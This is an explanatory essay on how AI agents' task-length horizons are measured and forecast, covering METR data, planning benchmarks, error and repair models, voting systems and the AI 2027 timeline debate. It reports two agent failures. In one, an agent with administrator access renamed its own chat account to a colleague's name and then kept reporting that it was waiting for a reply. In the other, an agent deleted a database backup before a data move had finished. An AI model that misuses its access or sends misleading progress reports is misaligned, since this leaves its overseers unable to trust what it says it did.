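No model is far ahead of the rest in the newest scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores a record 170 when Epoch counts only maths tests, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A model that had made a large general jump should lead in both subjects.

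Some forecasters also use the ECI to estimate the horizons of models that METR has not measured. One such estimate for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is more than a hundred times what OpenAI found on its own employees' tasks. The right comparison with real work is unclear, but the gap is a reason to use the ECI to date changes in growth rather than to estimate task lengths.

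Computer-use tests ask an agent to operate ordinary programs through the screen. When Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks and people completed about 72%. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on a successor test, OSWorld 2.0, of 72.6% for the new model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show how much agents improved at work that involves many small steps and frequent checking of the screen. They don't show that agents have just caught up with people, because the two tests use different tasks.

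The latest gain is also larger than it looks from the two success rates, because Astra is faster. In OpenAI's simulations, it needed about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75. METR's horizon doesn't capture this kind of progress because it measures whether an agent finishes a task, not how long it takes. If an agent became twice as fast but passed no more tasks, its horizon would stay the same, though an employer might well start using it for more work.

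Formal planning tests come closest to measuring planning alone. PlanBench, which Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues developed from 2022, includes problems in which the model must use legal moves to rearrange a few blocks into given stacks. A program checks every step of the plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved about 35% of the block problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8%.

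They then disguised the same problems by replacing the names of the objects and moves with misleading words. The logic stayed the same, so a system that planned by working through the rules should have done equally well. GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems, which suggests that its earlier successes depended on familiar wording. o1-preview solved 52.8%, so it could evidently plan from unfamiliar rules some of the time, but wording still mattered. Its plans also failed more often as they got longer, and it solved only about 24% of larger block problems that needed at least 20 steps.

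The increase from 35% to 98% within eighteen months may reflect a sudden jump in ability, but a score capped at 100% is poor evidence of one. If most of the problems are similarly difficult, a steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them for years and then solve nearly all of them within a short time. After that, the test can't measure further progress.

More recent tests require the agent to discover the rules as it plans. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Short, self-contained planning problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another, so long tasks are now the main place to look for further improvement.

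### Why growth became faster

The most common explanation is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. The method needs a quick and reliable score, so it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits the method with the gains in coding and maths, where programs can check the answers.

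The tasks in METR's suite suit this training because they are mostly software problems with automatic scoring. Time horizons on the suite should therefore grow faster than ability at work that no program can score. The bend may be real for checkable tasks but much weaker for other work.

Reinforcement learning also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they act, which seems to help with both planning and execution. The PlanBench results suggest better planning. For execution, GPT-5 did far better on the adding test of Sinha and colleagues than models that answered without reasoning. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of reasoning, since the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

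The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, several months after growth on the ECI appears to have sped up. Either something else started the faster growth or it began later than the fitted lines suggest. With so few leading models per year, the fitted date can easily be off by half a year.

Better scaffolds probably explain less of the growth on METR's chart. In January 2026 METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and ran five models on the original tasks with both. GPT-4o's horizon was longer with Vivaria (9.2 minutes, against 6.0 with Inspect), while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was longer with Inspect (164 minutes, against 122 with Vivaria). The largest of these differences is a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 of a doubling, whereas going from GPT-4's horizon to a working week takes more than nine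 doublings.

That comparison covers only general-purpose set-ups, and specialised ones may matter more in products. OpenAI reports that Astra and an updated version of Codex, its coding agent, together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination. The figure doesn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

### Two forecasts as checks

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes on the suite METR then used. Ryan Greenblatt had considered it plausible that agents would reach eight hours by that month, which would have been 1.8 doublings higher, or about a year of progress at the long-run rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he writes that he had thought there were fairly good arguments for a jump in progress, because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning and had begun training runs much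 larger than GPT-4's.

Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Companies invested much more in one ingredient of training, and growth became about 50% faster. This is good evidence against the idea that such an increase must lead to a sudden leap.

Later measurements make progress in 2025 look faster than it did at the time. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, time horizons doubled every 126 days on the original suite and every 89 days on the January 2026 suite. Greenblatt's main conclusion still holds, because GPT-5's revised horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes is less than half the eight hours he had thought possible.

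Cotra made the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, she forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February, and by 5 March she thought her forecast was much too low.

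She also considered evidence beyond the uncertain twelve-hour figure. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and adapted a large game to run on a new system. These projects would take a person weeks or months, though their goals were unusually precise and the results imperfect. She now guessed that agents would have a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it.

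Reaching that from Opus 4.6's twelve hours requires a doubling about every three and a half months. If the working week in METR's November update means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, but the result is at the top of the range she gave. It is well short of her March guess, with about a month of the year left. The January forecast gave too little weight to the faster recent trend, and the March revision started from a single, very uncertain measurement.

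Cotra also doubted that a horizon of hundreds of hours would mean much, because longer projects are easier to divide. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to split among several people, while a month-long project is much easier to split, and a project of several years always consists of smaller pieces. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others and keeping careful records. She thought this would probably not work fully, since people on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. The measured horizon could then keep growing at its steady pace while the amount of work agents can complete grows much faster.

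### Is the faster growth temporary?

The argument that the faster growth is temporary is based on how much computing reinforcement learning uses. When companies first used it to train reasoning models, it took up a small share of their computing. Suppose reinforcement learning uses one unit of computing and the rest of a training run uses 100. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 units to only 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, a company can expand it only as fast as it expands its total computing, so growth should fall back towards the older rate.

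Agents would keep their gains after the boost ended. Over two years, the horizon grows about 115-fold if it doubles every three and a half months, and about 11-fold if it doubles every seven. A two-year boost would therefore leave agents with horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have had, equal to two extra years of ordinary progress. The chart would bend upwards and later downwards. Some who made this argument in early 2026 expected the slowdown to begin that year and be complete in 2027.

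A full slowdown right after Opus 4.5 does not fit the results. Starting from that model's 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 17 hours a year later, less than half a working week. A slowdown that began after Opus 4.6 is much harder to rule out. Starting from twelve hours in February 2026, doubling every seven months gives about 31 hours by METR's November update, and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 75. Forty hours is between these projections and closer to the slower one. Both projections should be a little lower, because the models in the update came out before METR published it.

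METR's own fit deserves more weight than a comparison between two models with such uncertain horizons. According to Faisal, METR found that the exponential trend had not broken. The temporary-boost argument has therefore failed its earliest possible test, but the version that predicts a return to slower growth in 2027 has not yet been tested.

The argument also assumes that no other source of progress will replace reinforcement learning when its gains become expensive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Such gains may run out, but another discovery could produce new ones.

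Some evidence suggests that another source of growth has already appeared. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The baseline already includes most of the faster growth after 2024, so this would be a second acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI's help with research, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

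This finding is hard to reconcile with the time horizons. If they had also begun to grow twice as fast, they would be doubling about every 45 days, but METR's November estimate of the doubling time is more than twice that long. The two estimates may differ because one covers a single company and the other covers the best public models, or because the index and the horizon no longer rise together. Outsiders also can't easily judge the evidence from Anthropic, since the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. If the acceleration is real, it could hide a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning, so a steady trend through 2027 would not by itself show that the boost was permanent.

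## How reliability at each step and the repair of errors determine task length

METR's chart shows task lengths growing exponentially, but it doesn't show why. The simplest explanation treats a task as a chain of steps, each with some chance of going wrong. We can use this model to estimate whether steady improvement could produce a jump or a bend in task length, and how long agents might take to become reliable enough to cross a usefulness threshold.

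### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

50% length = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy at each step | 50% length | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
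|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% |

When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An agent at 99% accuracy needs to reach 99.5% for the first doubling, 99.75% for the second and 99.875% for the third. On a test of single steps, these shrinking gains would make progress seem to be stalling, which Sinha and colleagues call "the illusion of diminishing returns" in the title of their paper.

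In the formula, task length rises without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, but each doubling requires halving the error rate again, and there is no jump at any level of accuracy. The last column does resemble a usefulness threshold, since a 100-step job goes from almost certain to fail to fairly dependable while accuracy rises by less than ten percentage points.

Real agents follow the formula fairly often. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs covering 36 combinations of model and task type. A constant error rate gave the best fit in 28 of them. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. If the cliff moved to longer tasks, all the tasks just beyond its old position would become possible together, which could produce a sudden change in use. But these cliffs appear as tasks get longer for a fixed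 model, so they do not show that the critical length jumps from one model to the next.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task. But in the adding test of Sinha and colleagues, where a model looks up numbers and keeps a running total, models that answered without written reasoning became less accurate from turn to turn. The growing length of the text might have lowered their accuracy, or their own earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely.

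To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect, so the length of the text was no longer a problem for them. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in these large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a series of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another mistake.

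Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training with rewards for success may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the prompt. Deleting the history helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

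Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn. On one narrow task, DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning first, failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. METR's horizons did not rise as abruptly, perhaps because its tasks also need abilities that reasoning improved less.

In the same test, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, xAI's Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 was right about 99.99% of the time at each step and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points produced a fivefold difference in task length. The test is a weak guide to real projects, though, because the models were given the whole plan and got no credit for correcting mistakes.

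### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute. If so, its chance of success would halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, and this half-life would be its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of completing a one-day task but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

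If the hypothesis is right, the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability q is its 50% horizon multiplied by ln q / ln 0.5. The multiplier is 0.32 for 80% success and about 1/70 for 99%. As a test, the table compares the 80% multiplier with METR's estimates. The 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and the others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's corrected data.

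| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% divided by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for any model | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

The intervals are wide enough that no single model refutes the hypothesis, but every ratio is below the prediction. METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), likewise found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. The failures on very easy tasks that flatten METR's fitted curve explain only part of the gap, since Opus 4.6's ratio would still be only a little over 0.2 without them.

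People depart even further from a constant failure rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would leave a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for four half-lives.) The actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he noted that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

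### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, in which the failure rate can rise or fall over time:

chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and the failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model. It was usually about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people, and hardly changed as models improved. Better models failed less often throughout a task, but their failure rate did not fall any faster as the task went on.

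With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the ratios for the recent models in the table. The value of k matters more at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies 37 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a third estimate, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

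This uncertainty affects how soon agents might cross a usefulness threshold. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon, or just under two years at 3.6 months per doubling. With k at 0.6, it takes about ten doublings, or three years. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, so the delay would stay about the same, and employers would have advance warning of the change.

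However, the failure rate probably does not really fall as a task goes on. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can look like a changing failure rate, and Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help tell the two apart. If each task has a constant rate, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task. Requiring four successes out of four should therefore shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of four. It actually shortened by a factor of about 2.4, which suggests that the rate rises with length. In Zhao's main analysis of the January 2026 suite, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate. When he used only tasks with human times, none clearly did. No version of the analysis showed a falling rate.

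These calculations assume that the beginning of a long task is no harder than a short task, so Zhao tested this too. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, a chain of sums in which each result fed into the next. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

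So longer tasks may be riskier from the outset, and we can't tell from METR's data whether this is the case or the failure rate rises along the way. Zhao's sums are much simpler than agents' real work, but steps got harder as tasks lengthened both in his experiment and in that of Sinha and colleagues. Both experiments control the task directly, so they are better evidence on this point than a curve fitted across unrelated tasks.

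### Repairing mistakes

So far, any mistake has been fatal. In practice agents run tests, read error messages and undo bad changes. Suppose that an agent makes errors at a rate e per step and repairs a fraction r of them before they do harm. Only the rest, e(1−r), can ruin the task, so:

50% length ≈ 0.69 / (e(1−r))

An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps can then complete these lengths half the time:

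| Share of errors repaired | 50% length |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 69 steps |
| 50% | about 140 steps |
| 90% | about 690 steps |
| 99% | about 6,900 steps |
| 99.9% | about 69,000 steps |

Task length rises more and more steeply as r, the share of errors the agent repairs, approaches 1, but there is no sudden jump. To double the length of the tasks it can complete, the agent always has to halve the share of errors it misses, whether by going from 50% repaired to 75% or from 99% to 99.5%. If the missed share halves every year, task length doubles every year and the chart shows ordinary exponential growth.

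The result is different if r itself rises at a steady rate. Suppose an agent repairs no errors at the start, and the share it repairs rises by ten percentage points a year. Its 50% length takes five years to double from 69 steps to 140, then reaches about 350 after eight years and 690 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. Somebody who tracked only the finished tasks would see little change for years and then very rapid growth. The length becomes infinite only if the agent repairs every error by the tenth year, which seems unlikely, since the last errors are probably the hardest to notice.

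Some errors also cannot be repaired. An agent can fix a faulty line of code, but it cannot recall an email or restore a database after deleting the only backup. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and 2% of those errors are irreversible, its 50% length cannot exceed about 3,500 steps, even if it repairs every other error. It can go further only by making fewer errors.

Repairing an error takes further steps, which can introduce new errors. If an agent makes one error in every hundred steps, a 20-step repair creates a fifth of a new error on average, so the total work grows by only a quarter. A 100-step repair creates as many errors as it removes on average. This is a true threshold, since the agent can expect to finish only if each repair creates fewer than one new error on average. But any jump in performance would be less sharp than the threshold suggests, because the work needed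 is still very large just past the threshold and falls gradually from there, and because different kinds of mistake take different amounts of work to fix.

METR read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and a similar number by a newer model, and found the newer model much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. It still struggled when it got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Chen and colleagues report that, in the wider research, models similarly do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. A programmer's tests provide such evidence within seconds, so the same agent may repair most of its errors in code but few in work where nobody notices them for weeks.

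### Where long runs break

Studies of failed runs show more closely which errors go unrepaired. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate. One agent, for instance, deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data, so it could not recover when the move failed.

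The adding test could not reveal planning errors, because it supplied the plan. Longer tasks evidently give an agent more chances to fail at both planning and execution. The share of failures due to each cause is less certain, because a language model classified them, though its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced errors to their origin in 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents mostly answered difficult research questions. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In 31% of runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error. Restoring the agents to an earlier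 state would alone have been enough to correct the error in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

They also describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. No step was difficult, and checking the recipient's name would have revealed the problem.

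Because the study covers only failures, it leaves out every error that agents repaired, so it cannot give a value for r. A language model, Claude, also did the tracing. But the figures allow a rough estimate of the gain from better attention. About 63% of the runs contained contrary evidence that the agents did not act on. If they had used all of it and recovered, and the other failures had stayed as common, their 50% length would have grown about 2.7 times under the repair formula. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals about five months of progress. This would be noticeable, but far smaller than the jumps people expect when they predict that abilities will cross a threshold.

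### Voting and a million steps without an error

A system can also catch mistakes by making several independent attempts and taking the majority answer. Unlike repair, this method has a sharp threshold. Suppose the system makes five attempts at a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. The threshold is 50%, where voting has no effect. As the number of attempts grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% above the threshold and zero below it.

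In November 2025, a team mostly at Cognizant AI Lab used voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. Their system, MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), solved the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models working alone usually solve it with five or six disks but fail almost completely with more. MAKER solved it with 20, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

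Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the correct one wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

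At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the team saw in the model's shorter answers, the expected number of errors over the whole puzzle is about a thousand without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces this to about one, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect run. A lead of three raises that chance to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion steps would need a lead of about five. MAKER used a lead of three and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason before answering.

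The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model had no planning to do. A short description of the disks contained all the information needed for the next call. Every step was about equally easy and had one correct answer, so a program could count matching votes. In most projects, someone first has to work out the steps, and an early decision can affect work months later in ways that no short summary captures. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test long execution.

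Voting also fails when the attempts make the same mistake. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning and tended to be wrong in the same way. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In a task with varied steps, if the model's most likely answer to even one step is wrong, that step would probably ruin the run, and more votes would make the error more likely.

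The number of steps covered by each vote also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the result of many steps at once helped only slightly. Over many steps, few attempts are completely correct, and two attempts seldom match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a general theory of error correction, in which checks between agents can reduce errors almost to zero no matter how long the chain is. But the theory does not cover ordinary debate between agents, whose messages may be persuasive and confidently wrong, so it excludes many tasks in which the right answer is a matter of judgement.

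The voting threshold probably won't cause a sudden jump in what agents can do. Today's models passed it long ago on routine steps, where their reliability is far above 50%, but it still matters for hard steps, such as choosing an approach. If reliability on all the hard steps in a kind of project rose above 50% together, a voting system could go from useless to dependable with little change in the underlying model. But the hard steps probably differ too much for that, so models would pass 50% on one step at a time.

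### Could task lengths reach infinity?

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The best-known version comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its timeline model gave roughly 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The curve starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The second takes 4.1 months and the third 3.6. With first doubling time T and a reduction of α each time, n doublings take:

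T × (1 − (1−α)^n) / α

As n grows, the total time for n doublings approaches T/α, which here is 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. The curve looks unremarkable at first, but after three years a constant doubling time would give a horizon of 64 hours, while a shrinking one would give about 9,900 hours, or roughly five working years.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defends this kind of growth with two arguments. One is that an AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point. Strictly, this growth is relative to effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently companies use it.

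Their other argument is that long tasks require the same few skills repeatedly, at every scale. A person with a year-long project divides it into parts, attempts one, notices whether it worked, and then moves on, tries again or changes the plan. Doubling a task's length from one minute to two may require new specialist knowledge, but doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires more of these general skills. An agent that acquires them should therefore improve at all very long tasks at about the same time.

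Under the repair formula, task length becomes infinite only if the share of missed errors reaches zero. If agents halve that share at a steady pace, length grows exponentially but stays finite. For length to become infinite on a particular date, as the first argument requires, agents must halve the share faster and faster, and whether they will is in dispute. According to the argument from general skills, they might, because getting better at noticing mistakes would also help an agent notice mistakes in its own checking. No experiment has yet measured this effect.

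The most detailed objections come from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal points out that the date when the forecast horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens, not on the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. The forecasters gave no good reason for the 10% and did not vary it in their simulations. Many other curves grow faster than an exponential without reaching infinity.

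titotal also doubts that longer tasks get easier to add. The forecasters had suggested that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. But an amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job, while a year-long one usually needs somebody with years of experience. Models also have far fewer examples of year-long work to learn from. A recent speed-up is weak evidence too, because a one-off change in training could cause it.

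The forecasters accepted some of this. They agreed that their reasoning had been underdeveloped at publication, and they corrected a bug titotal had found, which moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. Fixing all the problems critics had raised moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. But the forecasters kept the faster-than-exponential curve, and after more thought said they should have given it more than 45%.

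Measured time horizons have not settled whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. The horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to a working week, reported in November 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in about 21 months. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, that growth would have taken 24 months if the doubling time had stayed constant and 19 if it had shrunk. The actual time falls between the two, and METR changed its tasks during the period. The two curves diverge clearly only at task lengths that nobody can yet measure well.

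The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that forecasting from them has "huge weaknesses". They were trying to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. It is unclear what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially time horizons will grow, so their forecasts differ vastly. The group now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, because it has less far to go and the shape of the curve therefore matters much less. To their surprise, the old method and the new ones gave similar dates.

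## Why a composite ability can rise quickly when its parts improve slowly

A long project takes many steps and several different skills, and weakness in any one skill can ruin the work. Zhu and Cai list five things an agent's model has to do: choose the right subgoal, fill in the tool call correctly, recognise when a result is incomplete or misleading, keep the information it will need, and stop for the right reason. Finishing the project is a composite ability that depends on all of these skills, and it can improve much faster than they do. This could produce a jump in what agents can do, or take them quickly past a usefulness threshold.

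### Multiplying five skills

Suppose a job needs all five skills, each skill has some probability of not failing during the job, and the skills fail independently. The chance of finishing is then the product of the five probabilities. The table shows five equally good skills that each improve by five percentage points a year.

| Year | Each skill | Chance of finishing | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
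| 0 | 0.70 | 0.17 | – |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Each skill improves by about a third, while the chance of finishing more than quadruples. But the rise steepens only gradually. If each of n skills succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing rises np^(n−1) times as fast as p, so with five skills it can never rise more than five times as fast.

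If four skills stay at 0.95 while the fifth rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of finishing rises from 0.08 to 0.73. That chance is always 0.81 times the fifth skill, so it rises slightly more slowly than the skill does, and can rise suddenly only if the skill does. Improving the fifth skill adds more when the other four are higher. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 adds 6 percentage points when the others are at 0.7, and 20 points when they are at 0.95.

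The first non-stop Atlantic flight was more abrupt because a plane with almost enough range still couldn't make it across. A job for an agent could have a similar cut-off, for instance if the agent had to consider a whole program at once. But different jobs would have different cut-offs, so average performance across many jobs would still rise gradually.

### Overlapping failures and substitutes

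The size of the rise depends heavily on the assumption that the skills fail independently. If some jobs are harder in every respect, the skills will tend to fail on the same jobs. In the extreme case, the chance of finishing equals the weakest skill's probability of success, so in the first example it rises only from 0.70 to 0.95. At the other extreme, the skills fail on different jobs as far as possible. The chance of finishing can then stay at zero until every skill passes 0.80, and reach 0.75 when they are all at 0.95. The same five measurements are therefore compatible with a sharp rise or with one no greater than that of the skills themselves. METR found that agents often pass or fail the same task on every run, which is some evidence that difficulty is concentrated in particular tasks and that multiplying the probabilities may exaggerate the rise.

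Skills can also substitute for one another. Chen and colleagues distinguish the amount of text a model can attend to at once from long-term memory, which preserves information across steps or sessions. A scaffold can summarise earlier work so that a model with a short context can continue a long task, and good notes of this kind can partly replace long-term memory. Suppose that memory works with probability 0.1 and that notes, independently, are sufficient with probability 0.8. At least one of them then works with probability 0.82. If the other four skills each work with probability 0.95, the chance of finishing the task is 0.67, and raising memory to 0.9 increases it only to 0.80. Without the notes, the same improvement in memory raises the chance from 0.08 to 0.73.

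### The debate on emergent abilities

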